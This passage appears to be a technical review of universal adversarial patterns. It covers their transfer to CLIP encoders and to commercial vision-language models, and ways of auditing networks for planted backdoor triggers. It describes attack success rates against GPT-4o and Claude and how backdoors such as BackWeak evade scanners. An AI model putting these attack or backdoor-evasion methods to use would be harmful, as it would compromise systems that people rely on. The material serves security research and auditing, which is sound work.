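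Their targets were random, so some of the signal could be leakage. The X-ray result may be an exception because there were only two classes. If the attack always changed the class, each target was the opposite of the original label. The visible signs of pneumonia were then paired with the wrong label throughout training, and leakage could not explain the 81.6%.

Features that help on familiar images can reduce accuracy when the images change. On the tissue slides, normal training gave 88.6% accuracy and adversarial training gave 76.1%. When Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on slides with blur, noise and other corruptions, adversarial training did better, with 45.8% accuracy compared with 24.9%.

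Non-robust features may also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ImageNet photographs that a normal network got wrong but an adversarially trained one got right. They found 2,140 for ResNet-50, or 4.3% of the test set. The normal network classified 31.8% of these correctly once fine detail was removed.

That figure needs a control. Any two imperfect networks will disagree on some images, and selecting one network's mistakes guarantees that its accuracy on them starts at zero. Almost any change to the images could then correct a few borderline cases. The normal network's average confidence on these photographs was only 52%, so many were probably borderline. Running the same test on disagreements between two normally trained networks would show how much of the recovery is due to non-robust features.

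Jiaming Zhang and colleagues next transplanted the fine detail from the misclassified photographs onto photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The normal network gave the new photograph the original's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Since the misleading detail worked only in its original photograph, and a universal pattern works on most photographs, the detail behind these errors is not simply a naturally occurring universal pattern.

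### The claim that universal patterns explore unlearned space

Zhao and colleagues claim that universal perturbations explore regions the network has not learned, which could mean two things. The claim is probably true if it refers to the perturbed images themselves. A photograph of a dog with a faint, repeated bird's head all over it is unlike anything in the training set, so the network has had no chance to learn how to classify it.

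Universal patterns contain at least some features that help to classify real photographs. A new network trained on them with shifted labels scored up to 19.1%, even though the visible objects in the training images pushed it toward wrong answers. If the patterns had nothing to do with what networks learn about classes, the network should have scored no better than guessing.

It is still unclear how much the patterns contain of the classes they target. The score of 23.2% could be low partly because the patterns exploit weaknesses unrelated to the class, but memorisation could also have kept it low. Park and colleagues tested only two image datasets, with ten classes each, and averaged the results over all the targets. That average would hide a difference between classes, such as a "bird" pattern with many bird features and a "truck" pattern with almost no truck features.

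## Testing the pattern on other networks and deployed systems

One way to test a pattern is to add it to pictures and give them to a network that wasn't used to find it. This is quicker than training a new network. If the pattern works on the second network too, this is called transfer. Transfer matters to attackers because companies rarely publish the weights of the systems they sell. It is also evidence about what the pattern contains, but it has several possible explanations. The two networks may share a feature, such as a texture that both treat as a sign of a hen. They may share a weakness unrelated to hens, perhaps because their features overlap in the same way. Or their designs may be so similar that they share the same quirks.

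A changed label is weak evidence of shared features, since many kinds of disruption can change a label. If a second network picks the attacker's target out of 1,000 classes, an unrelated weakness is a much less likely explanation, especially if the two networks have different architectures and training data.

### Early tests between ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' untargeted patterns transferred well, and the one they computed on VGG-19 fooled every other network they tested more than half the time. Targeted patterns rarely moved images to the target class on other networks. A pattern that Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed on VGG-16 moved 13.69% of images to the target class on VGG-19, which has almost the same design with three more layers, but only 0.01% on ResNet-152. All three networks were trained on the same photographs and classes, so different training data can't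 explain the failure on ResNet-152, and the pattern must have relied on something particular to the VGG design.

In 2021, Park and colleagues found that universal patterns transfer less well than image-specific perturbations. This fits the poor results that universal patterns had in the group's relabelling tests. If transfer comes mainly from features that different networks learn from the same data, universal patterns seem to contain fewer of these features than image-specific perturbations do.

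### Searching on many encoders

Attackers have since gained better networks on which to search for perturbations, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on a huge number of captioned web images brings the embedding of each picture close to that of its caption. CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a hen". Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use a CLIP image encoder as their first stage.

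In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed patterns on pools of 16, 32 or 64 encoders of this type, changing each pixel by at most 12 out of 255. Each step of the search uses only a few encoders from the pool, favouring those that the pattern has fooled least so far and those that the search has seldom used. They tested the patterns on nine encoders outside the pools.

Their untargeted score is the share of normal performance that the pattern destroys, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% scores 50%. For targeted patterns, they used ten descriptions, such as a great white shark flying over a bridge, and added one at a time to each dataset's list of classes. The attack succeeded on an image if the encoder preferred that description to every real class. The averages were:

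| Encoders in the pool | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted score, eight datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Untargeted score, ImageNet only | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Targeted success, eight datasets | – | 75.8% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Targeted success, ImageNet only | – | 50.1% | 56.0% | 57.2% |

Most of the gain over a single encoder came from having a varied pool, although Huang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to favouring the encoders that are hardest to fool. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 scored 66.9%, only 2.3 points less than their method.

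Their comparisons also include good evidence that some of the same changes disrupt both ordinary classifiers and CLIP encoders, although the two learn from different pictures and for different purposes. A pattern that other researchers had computed on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers scored 30.9% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 31.2% for a pattern from one CLIP encoder.

The patterns also worked on four vision-language models. The untargeted pattern from the largest pool reduced the models' captioning performance on COCO photographs by 29% to 64%, measured against captions written by people. The four results are not fully independent, because OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share one image encoder, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 share another.

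Huang and colleagues say that targeted patterns made the models' replies closely match the target text, but their measure of shared word sequences averaged only 11 to 18 out of 100 on COCO. For the target "I am going to destroy all of your belongings", BLIP-2's caption for a view of London was "I am of destruction", while LLaVA's mentioned luggage and bags. The pattern seems to have conveyed some of the wording to BLIP-2 and the idea of belongings to LLaVA.

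### Naming the target in text

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single CLIP model to attack ordinary classifiers. Their method, UnivIntruder, needs only the class names and a public collection of photographs. It searches for a pattern that moves the embedding of a pizza photograph in the direction that leads from "pizza" to "hen" in CLIP's text embeddings, and away from the names of other classes. For the ImageNet tests, they removed all of ImageNet's classes from the public collection, so the search used no photographs labelled as hens.

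They report a targeted success rate of up to 85% on ImageNet, reached on MobileNet V2, the most vulnerable of 23 networks. This was with a cap of 32 out of 255, at which people can usually see the noise. The average over all 23 networks was 67%, and the lowest was 28%, on a Swin transformer. With a cap of 16, the average was about 30%. The older ImageNet patterns had a cap of 10, which partly explains their much lower rates.

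The source network's architecture also matters. CleanSheet, an earlier universal method, uses several convolutional networks trained on the victim's own training data as its sources. At a cap of 32, it succeeded on 52% to 70% of images for families of convolutional networks, but only 25% to 28% for two families of transformers. Using one CLIP transformer as the source, Xu and colleagues succeeded on 66% to 85% of images for the convolutional families and 41% to 63% for the transformers.

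Their search has to include the names of the other classes. When they left these out and only pushed images toward "hen", success on ResNets fell from 78% to 20%. The exact wording of the names matters much less. Replacing them with looser descriptions, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by about five points at most.

Success also depends on the target class. The success rate averaged 70% for "hen" and 69% for "sombrero", but only 23% for "Labrador retriever". ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so networks may have recognised a dog but chosen another breed. "Labrador retriever" was among the five highest-scoring classes for 63% of images.

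### Commercial systems

Xu and colleagues also tested "hen" patterns on commercial vision-language models, using 100 photographs and a cap of 16. They sorted the models' answers as follows:

| What the answer mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the real object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, describing the hen as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
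| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the real object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

An answer counts as a success in this test if it mentions a hen and doesn't call it an overlay. The success rate is 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. An attacker who needs the hen to replace the real object in the answer would succeed much less often, on 16% of images with GPT-4o.

Answers that describe an overlay should also count when the goal is to find out what the pattern contains. GPT-4o was harder to fool than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but mentioned a hen nearly as often, in 78% of its answers compared with 80%.

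On four image search services, more than 40% of the results matched the target exactly. The reported success rates of 53% to 84% also count other birds and objects with hen-like shapes or colours. All the vision-language models in these tests are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, define the target with a picture instead of a word. They look for one pattern that, when added to any photograph, makes open image encoders respond much as they do to the target picture. The pattern can change each pixel value only up to a cap, such as 16 out of 255. They then test the pattern on closed models. To judge success, they use a keyword check or another AI model to compare the closed model's description of the altered photograph with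 its description of the target picture.

On photographs not used in the search, the attack beat the best earlier universal method's success rate by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. An operator can't tell from these differences how often the attack works.

Each search starts from a pattern already trained on many other targets, which makes the search faster and sometimes more successful. Lu and colleagues say that this starting pattern captures structure shared across targets. If so, these patterns may transfer partly for reasons unrelated to the class they are aimed at. Adding the starting pattern alone to photographs would show whether it disrupts models in general or favours particular objects.

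### Changing an answer or choosing it

A vision-language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a changed answer is a much looser standard than a changed class label. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured whether an attack disrupted the answer separately from whether it delivered the attacker's chosen content. They first computed an image meant to make models produce a particular phrase, such as a web address. They then used a second network to turn that image into faint noise for ordinary photographs, with pixel changes capped at 16 out of 255.

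The study compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with and without the noise. A text-matching program found changes in 66.4% of pairs, and an AI judge rated the change substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 pairs, or 0.756%, had any content related to the target, and two contained the target phrase itself. The successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would fit.

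This does not mean that targeted patterns almost never work on vision-language models, because delivering an exact phrase is harder than making a model mention a hen. Liu and Lao also say that turning the image into noise removes some of the phrase's details. None of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers changed in their tests, but Huang and colleagues found it the most affected of their four models, even with a smaller cap. BLIP-2 is therefore not immune to universal patterns in general, and the contrast suggests that Liu and Lao's method loses information.

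Some models take several pictures at once, and an attacker may control only a few of them. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (*LAMP*, 2026) designed patterns that are added to two of the pictures but also affect how a model processes the others. They computed the patterns on the model Mantis-CLIP, with a cap of 12 out of 255, and tested them on seven models and five sets of questions. On average, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time, counting any wrong answer as a success.

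Such a count also includes mistakes the network would have made without the pattern. The success rate was 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, even though the search did not use Qwen-VL-Chat. Patterns usually work best on the network they were computed on, so the higher rate probably includes many questions that Qwen-VL-Chat would have missed anyway.

Ishmam and colleagues also tried X-Transfer's pattern on Mantis-CLIP, where it averaged 47% on the same questions. Ordinary mistakes affect both rates equally, but the comparison favours their own patterns because they computed those on Mantis-CLIP.

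Attackers can change the text as well. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) add the same faint pattern to every picture and put the same replacement word in every text. They compute both on one model, then test them on others with tasks such as matching pictures to captions, writing captions and locating described objects.

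In one version, the new word replaces the most important word in the text. A caption such as "a hen on a fence" would be harder to match to its picture without "hen", whatever word took its place. Researchers therefore need to compare the replacement word with an ordinary word in the same position to see whether it has any special effect. They also need to test the picture pattern alone to measure how much it contributes.

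### Pathology models

Hospitals and researchers are starting to use large image encoders trained on tissue slides, with smaller programs that turn the encoders' output into a diagnosis or measurement. A pattern that works on many encoders could affect all the programs built on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, 2025) tested seven such encoders. For each, they trained a simple classifier to recognise nine tissue types from the encoder's output on unaltered images. They then measured its accuracy on images from other patients, after adding an untargeted pattern that could change each pixel by at most 20 brightness steps.

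The pattern computed on the encoder UNI2-h lowered that encoder's accuracy to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise with the same cap on its strength had almost no effect. On slides from a different collection, with six types of tumour, accuracy fell by about 20%. These tests used small pieces of slides and classifiers built for the study, so they don't show what would happen in a hospital's full diagnostic system.

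Wang and colleagues conclude that separately trained encoders represent tissue in similar ways, and that the pattern exploits this similarity. But all seven encoders are vision transformers that cut each image into squares 14 pixels wide, and the patterns often have a visible grid that lines up with those squares. The encoders may therefore share a weakness in how they process the squares. A useful control would be a vision transformer that uses the same square size but was trained on everyday photographs. If the pattern damaged it just as badly, shared tissue features could not be the main explanation.

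The errors also varied between encoders. The pattern did not push the classifiers toward one tissue type, so these results are evidence of a shared vulnerability but not of a shared class feature.

### Shared concepts or shared training

The "hen" patterns are better evidence of shared class features. The 23 ImageNet classifiers learned from labelled photographs, without CLIP's captions, yet they classified most of the altered images as "hen" and ranked it among their top five classes for 95% of them. The other classes they ranked highly were often similar to hens. VGG-16, for example, gave one altered photograph of a monkey a 35% probability of being a hen and a 26% probability of being a partridge. An arbitrary weakness would be unlikely to make so many networks predict the same kind of bird.

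Models can respond to the same cue for hens without sharing a concept of a hen. When Xu and colleagues added their pattern to a picture of a pizza, GPT-4 described chickens behind a wire fence. When they added it to a picture of bread, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a hen in a wire cage. Neither original picture showed any wire. Photographs of hens often include coops, so the pattern may contain a mesh texture that the models associate with hens. Alternatively, the models may have recognised something bird-like and interpreted the remaining noise as wire.

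Text has limited advantages over pictures as a target. Xu and colleagues also ran the search with example pictures instead of class names. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the name worked at least about as well as 16 pictures per class. In a test on recognising 83 celebrities, a single picture of the person worked better than the name, and four pictures raised success above 90%, though here they also adjusted the pattern to fit each face. A name is therefore useful only if CLIP has already learned what the named person or thing looks like. The name selects visual features that CLIP learned from pictures, and those features have to work on the other network.

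Networks trained on the same data can learn the same features, including both real parts of an animal and coincidences such as wire. Huang and colleagues found that a pattern reflects what its source encoders were trained on. When they used four encoders fine-tuned on aerial images, the patterns looked like aerial images, whether the search used aerial images or ImageNet photographs. With their usual pool of 16 encoders, switching the search photographs from ImageNet to COCO lowered the average untargeted score only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

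One of Xu and colleagues' results also suggests that earlier training matters. On CIFAR-100, their "road" pattern succeeded on only 15% of images for ResNets, but on 93% for vision transformers, which had trained on other images before learning CIFAR-100. Transformers were not easier to fool in general, since on ImageNet they resisted the "hen" pattern better than most convolutional networks. The most likely explanation is that their earlier training gave them features more like CLIP's, though the two tests used different targets and datasets.

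Xu and colleagues got an average success rate of 70% with CLIP as the source model, 65% with ImageBind and 52% with SigLIP. These results don't settle whether the patterns rely on real class features or coincidental cues, because all three models learned to link pictures with text and could share both.

A better test would control the training data. Researchers could train three encoders on separate collections of photographs, two with many hens behind wire and the third with hens but no wire in front of them. They could then compute a "hen" pattern on one of the first two encoders and try it on the other two. If it produced "hen" about as often on both, the pattern would have to contain features of the bird itself.

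## Auditing a model for planted triggers and spurious cues

When researchers plant a pattern in a network, they know what a search for class-level patterns should find. The standard method, BadNets, stamps a small pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues used it to plant white squares in four networks that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. The squares covered roughly 1% of the image and made the networks assign at least 97% of stamped images to the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2.6 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor.

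### Finding the smallest pattern for each class

An auditor usually has the network and some ordinary images, but doesn't know the trigger or its target class. Neural Cleanse therefore treats every class as a possible target. It uses the mask formula from the pasted-pixel search and optimises both the picture $p$ and the mask $m$:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_{CE}(m*p+(1-m)*x)\big]+\lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

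Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on mask size, during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of images. It then measures the pattern's size, whereas Zhao and colleagues fix the size and measure the success rate.

If a planted trigger of 16 white pixels makes a model label any picture "stop sign", the smallest pattern that produces that label needs at most 16 pixels. The other classes have no trigger, so their smallest patterns should be much larger.

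To decide which patterns are unusually small, Neural Cleanse computes the median pattern size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Each class gets an anomaly index, which is the distance of its pattern size from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If the sizes follow a bell curve, the index is roughly the number of standard deviations from the middle. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

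Suppose a network's ten classes have pattern sizes of 14, 80, 84, 88, 90, 92, 96, 98, 101 and 105. The median is 91 and the median distance from it is 7, so the divisor is about 10.4. The class with size 14 has an index of 77/10.4, or 7.4, so the rule flags it. The class with the next smallest pattern has an index of 1.1.

Now suppose the smallest size is 68 instead of 14. The median and the MAD stay the same, and the index is 23/10.4, or 2.2. The rule still flags the class, although its pattern is three quarters of the typical size. Such a class may simply be slightly easier to imitate than the others.

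Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That overstates the evidence, because if ordinary classes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would fall that far below the median. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, that would mean about 29 false alarms. The rule wrongly flagged 23 people in the backdoored version but nobody in the clean version, so the bell curve is only a rough guide.

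### How closely the recovered pattern matches the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on six backdoored networks, four of their own and two face recognisers from another group. The face recognisers' triggers were designed to excite particular neurons strongly. The rule flagged the right class in all six networks, with indices above 3, and none of the matching clean networks had an index above 2. The sizes below are the sums of the mask values, so a solid patch of 16 pixels has size 16.

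| Network | Planted trigger | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, neuron-based square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, neuron-based watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

For the four white-square triggers, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar. For the two neuron-based triggers, the search found a smaller pattern that caused the same error just as well, but it appeared in a different place and looked different.

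A recovered pattern and the planted trigger can rely on different neurons. In the network with the neuron-based square, Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. An auditor who tested only the recovered pattern might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

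The white squares and their recovered patterns were more closely related. After brief retraining on ordinary images, the squares still worked on over 93% of images. Retraining on correctly labeled images, some with the recovered patterns added, reduced this to under 7%.

### Triggers that escape the comparison

A large trigger can be hard to distinguish by size from the patterns for uninfected classes. On traffic signs, the rule stopped working when the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. On a model that recognized 1,283 faces, it could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture, because the patterns for uninfected classes were larger too.

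An attacker can also make triggers harder to detect by planting many of them. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 traffic signs, there were too many infected classes for them to be clear outliers. The search still recovered the triggers, so an auditor who inspected the patterns could have found the infected classes that the outlier rule missed. Finding triggers that work only on images from one class requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes.

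Other triggers don't fit the mask formula. An attacker might train a network to respond to a photographic style, which changes different pixels in different ways in each picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods that look for a fixed pixel pattern fail to detect these backdoors. *UNICORN* (2023) therefore searches over more general changes to the input, and the triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average. But *BEAGLE* (2023) illustrates with several attacks that scanning by trigger recovery becomes ineffective when the auditor doesn't know the details of the attack.

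A trigger can sometimes be recovered from a single image. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) start from one ordinary picture and follow the gradient toward the target class on a smoothed version of the network that resists small perturbations. On backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the resulting patterns caused close to 100% of other images to be classified as the target class. A search on one image normally produces a perturbation specific to that image, but smoothing probably makes such perturbations harder to use, so the planted trigger becomes the easiest way to reach the target class.

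### Pasted pixels on backdoored and clean networks

Zhao and colleagues tested their search on networks backdoored with BadNets, with each CIFAR-10 class as the target in turn. They selected just 1% of the pixels from a canvas, or about ten pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. The resulting patterns were highly predictive of the target class on the backdoored networks, while patterns of the same size had almost no effect on normally trained networks.

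The patterns also resembled the planted triggers. Their shape and position were close to the original when the networks had trained on unaltered pictures, but changed somewhat when training had included random shifts, crops and flips. Because Zhao and colleagues knew the triggers in advance, the resemblance is good evidence that the search can recover something a network has learned.

The search gives weaker evidence that clean networks have no small triggers, because it can only use pixels that a canvas already contains. This limits it severely when it may choose only ten. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) let the search choose the colours as well. They found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made a clean VGG-16 classify 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images as one target class.

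That patch was smaller than a trigger covering 4.6% of the picture that other researchers had planted in an ImageNet network. The results for VGG-16 and Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 aren't directly comparable, and the smaller patch is a single example, not an average over classes. Even so, it shows that a strong pattern covering about 1% of the picture isn't necessarily a planted trigger.

### Natural backdoors

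Tao and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor" for a fixed change that makes a normally trained model misclassify inputs, although people would still give them the original label. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse detected 24 of them, and the best existing scanner detected 65.

The total includes very different kinds of change to the image. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, small patches succeeded on 76% to 96% of images. Replacing half of each picture with half of another succeeded on almost 100%, unsurprisingly, since the new half can contain real evidence for another class. Slightly warping the picture, which works well as a planted trigger, averaged only 31.5%. The small patches are therefore the most worrying result for an auditor who relies on the size of a change to detect planted triggers.

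Some natural triggers show recognisable parts of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet network label 78% of hummingbird photographs "junco", another bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. An attacker could use it as a trigger, but it also contains features that the network should use to recognise juncos.

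Similar classes make this problem worse. In one round of TrojAI, a US government competition for detecting backdoors, the networks classified artificial traffic signs. One clean network had two classes of blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, flagged the network because a copy of that symbol was enough to change the class. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

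Allowing larger patterns doesn't solve the problem. The planted shapes in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow patterns of up to 3,200 pixels to include them all. At that limit, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

### Comparing a trigger with the difference between classes

Liu and colleagues reduce these false alarms by comparing what a trigger changes inside the network with what normally separates the two classes:

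1. Take ordinary images from the original class and the target class, and choose an inner layer of the network.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between the classes also swaps the predictions.
3. Repeat this for the original class with and without the recovered trigger.
4. Treat the trigger as natural if the two sets of neurons have enough in common.

For example, the neurons that separate hummingbirds from juncos might respond to beaks, eyes and plumage. If the trigger mostly affects those neurons, it probably works by adding junco features. If it mostly affects other neurons, it may be a planted shortcut.

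Adding this test to ABS removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but raised the rate of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Some misses are probably unavoidable, because an attacker could plant a real junco's beak as the trigger, and the comparison would then find the normal difference between the two birds.

A natural trigger is still a weakness, even though nobody planted it. Liu and colleagues count natural triggers as false alarms because they are looking for tampering, but Tao and colleagues count them as findings because they are looking for anything an attacker can exploit. Auditors have to state whether they are trying to detect tampering or find exploitable weaknesses.

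### Planted triggers that also work on clean networks

Testing a suspicious pattern on a clean network with the same classes seems an easy way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, patterns recovered from backdoored networks did not work on clean networks, although patterns from clean networks did work on backdoored ones.

Tao and colleagues provide more evidence that different networks share natural triggers. They computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tested them on networks with different architectures. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. They conclude that the training data are an important cause. This is plausible, but searching on three networks together also favours triggers that transfer.

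The comparison fails if an attacker plants a trigger that was already effective. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, found this problem in research on distillation, where a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher". Attackers who publish a backdoored teacher want the backdoor to reach the student, and an earlier attack, ADBA, optimises its trigger to do this. Wang and Zhao also tested the optimised trigger on clean networks.

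The first two rows show success rates for a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for a set of 50 ImageNet classes:

| Trigger | On a clean teacher | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | almost 100% |
| ADBA, ImageNet | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet | 5.8% | 99.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger was a strong universal perturbation even before it was planted, and planting added only three percentage points to its effect. A clean reference network would have responded to it almost as strongly as the backdoored one. On ImageNet, nearly all of the trigger's effect came from planting, but planting lowered the teacher's normal accuracy from 74% to 27%, a drop that would be easy to notice.

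BackWeak's own trigger is deliberately weak. The search for it pushes images toward the target class but pauses whenever the trigger succeeds on more than 5% of them. The attacker then trains the network to respond to the trigger by making very small changes to the weights. With one common form of distillation on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93% to 99% of images in three types of student network.

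This kind of trigger does almost nothing on a clean network, so it passes the clean-reference test as intended. But an auditor has to find it first, and it is a faint change spread over the whole image. Neural Cleanse's measure of size may not suit such changes. Blending another picture into all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at one-sixteenth strength gives a mask total of 64, compared with 16 for a solid four-by-four square, even though the square is easier to see.

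### Testing a cue with natural objects

A network can also learn a misleading association without anyone planting it. Researchers then have no trigger to compare with, but they can describe the suspected cue and look for it in ordinary objects. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) presents a search designed to make such cues easier to describe.

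Instead of changing pixels directly, they change the inner activity of BigGAN, an image generator that has already learned to produce realistic pictures. They paste the generator's output onto photographs as a patch covering a sixteenth of the area. For a patch $a$ and target class $t$, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_{CE}(x\text{ with }a,\,t)\big]+\lambda_1 V(a)+\lambda_2 F(a)+\lambda_3 H(a)-\lambda_4\,\ell_{CE}(a,t).$$

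The first term rewards patches that make the network predict the target class. $V$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $F$ is high if a separate network classifies the patch as artificial. $H$ is high if a classifier's prediction for the patch is uncertain, so lowering it favours a recognisable object. The last term rewards patches that the classifier doesn't associate with the target class when they are shown alone.

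That last term matters because a patch that looks like a fly would reveal little about why a network misclassifies other things as flies. Casper and colleagues want a patch that people recognise as something else, because it can suggest which feature of that other object the network associates with flies.

In one example, an ordinary pixel-level patch that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies showed fine texture and no clear object, while the generator's patch had coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the circles mattered, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network gave the original picture a 55% probability of being a bee and the altered one a 97% probability of being a fly.

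The traffic light is much better evidence than the circles alone, because nobody optimised its pixels to fool the network. It also shows that a researcher can check an interpretation of a pattern by using it to predict the effect of something new. But the network was not very confident about the bee to begin with, and another object in the same place might also have changed its prediction. Pasting traffic lights, plain grey boxes and objects without circles into many bee photographs would show how much the circles contribute.

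Even a confirmed cue may not be entirely spurious. Many flies have large, round, colourful eyes, so coloured circles could be a real feature of the class that the network responds to in the wrong setting. The network's mistake would then be giving this feature more weight than the rest of the bee.

Casper and colleagues also tested whether their patches worked simply because they added another object. Ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, gave an average target probability of only 0.24%, far below that of the generated patches. Patches made by changing pixels directly were the least effective in the same comparison, but the search also penalised their fine detail, so the result doesn't show that a generator makes stronger attacks than unrestricted pixel changes would.

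The same approach could test whether wire is a misleading cue for hens in the commercial models that described both. If it is, pasting in photographs of plain wire mesh should make the models more likely to mention hens.

### Words that change a text classifier's answer

Text triggers are easier to read than pixel patterns, but why they work can be just as unclear. Tao and colleagues searched 14 normally trained language classifiers and found triggers of at most ten words for all of them, with success rates above 80%.

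For a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, the single word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of test reviews in two collections. In one example, it made the model label a positive review negative. In another, the words "compelling refreshing refreshing" made the model label a negative review positive.

Those two triggers suggest different problems. "Compelling" and "refreshing" are normal words of praise, so they are valid evidence of a positive review, but the model gives them too much weight. "Tomatoes" expresses no opinion about a film. One of the collections comes from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, so the model may have learned the word from mentions of the site or from the phrase "rotten tomatoes".

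To check whether a trigger containing "tomatoes" exploits an imbalance in the training data, researchers could count how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews. If it is much more common in the negative ones, they could balance the counts, retrain the model and try the trigger again. A large fall in its success rate would show that the imbalance was a cause. Replacing "tomatoes" with "potatoes" in the trigger would show whether the model responds to that particular word or to any word that seems out of place.

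Even a readable trigger and a clear imbalance in the training data wouldn't show whether someone planted the association, because an attacker who can add reviews to the training set could create the same pattern on purpose.

### Judging a suspicious pattern

An auditor should search for a pattern for every class with the same settings and record each pattern's size and success rate. It also helps to repeat the search on a clean reference network with the same classes. If "blue octagon with a cross" needs an unusually small pattern on both networks, the likely reason is that it resembles another class. If it needs one only on the suspect network, a planted trigger becomes more likely.

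The auditor should then try the suspicious pattern on the reference network, describe any visible cue, and test natural examples of it on the suspect network. These results suggest different explanations:

| Pattern on the clean reference | Natural examples of the cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Little effect | A planted trigger, or a weakness of one set of weights |
| Little effect | Strong effect | A cue in the suspect's training data, accidental or planted |
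| Strong effect | Strong effect | A cue that both networks have learned |
| Strong effect | Little effect | A universal perturbation, or a wrong description of the cue |

No row in the table proves that a network is clean. An attacker can plant a pattern that also works on the reference model, as the ADBA trigger shows. The reference model might also have been trained on the same contaminated data, so training one on data from a trusted source is safer than downloading another public model.

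False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. About half the networks in TrojAI have backdoors, but the share among downloaded networks could be far lower. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks have backdoors, and a scanner detects nine of them but also flags 40% of the clean ones. It raises 405 alarms, of which 396 are false. If a further test removes 78% of the false alarms and keeps six of the nine real detections, 93 alarms remain and only about one in 16 is real. Before rejecting a flagged network, an auditor therefore needs to investigate the pattern and, if possible, the training data.

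## Training networks to resist the patterns

An auditor who finds a harmful pattern can retrain the network on correctly labeled images that contain it. This usually makes the network resistant to that pattern, but an attacker can then search for another.

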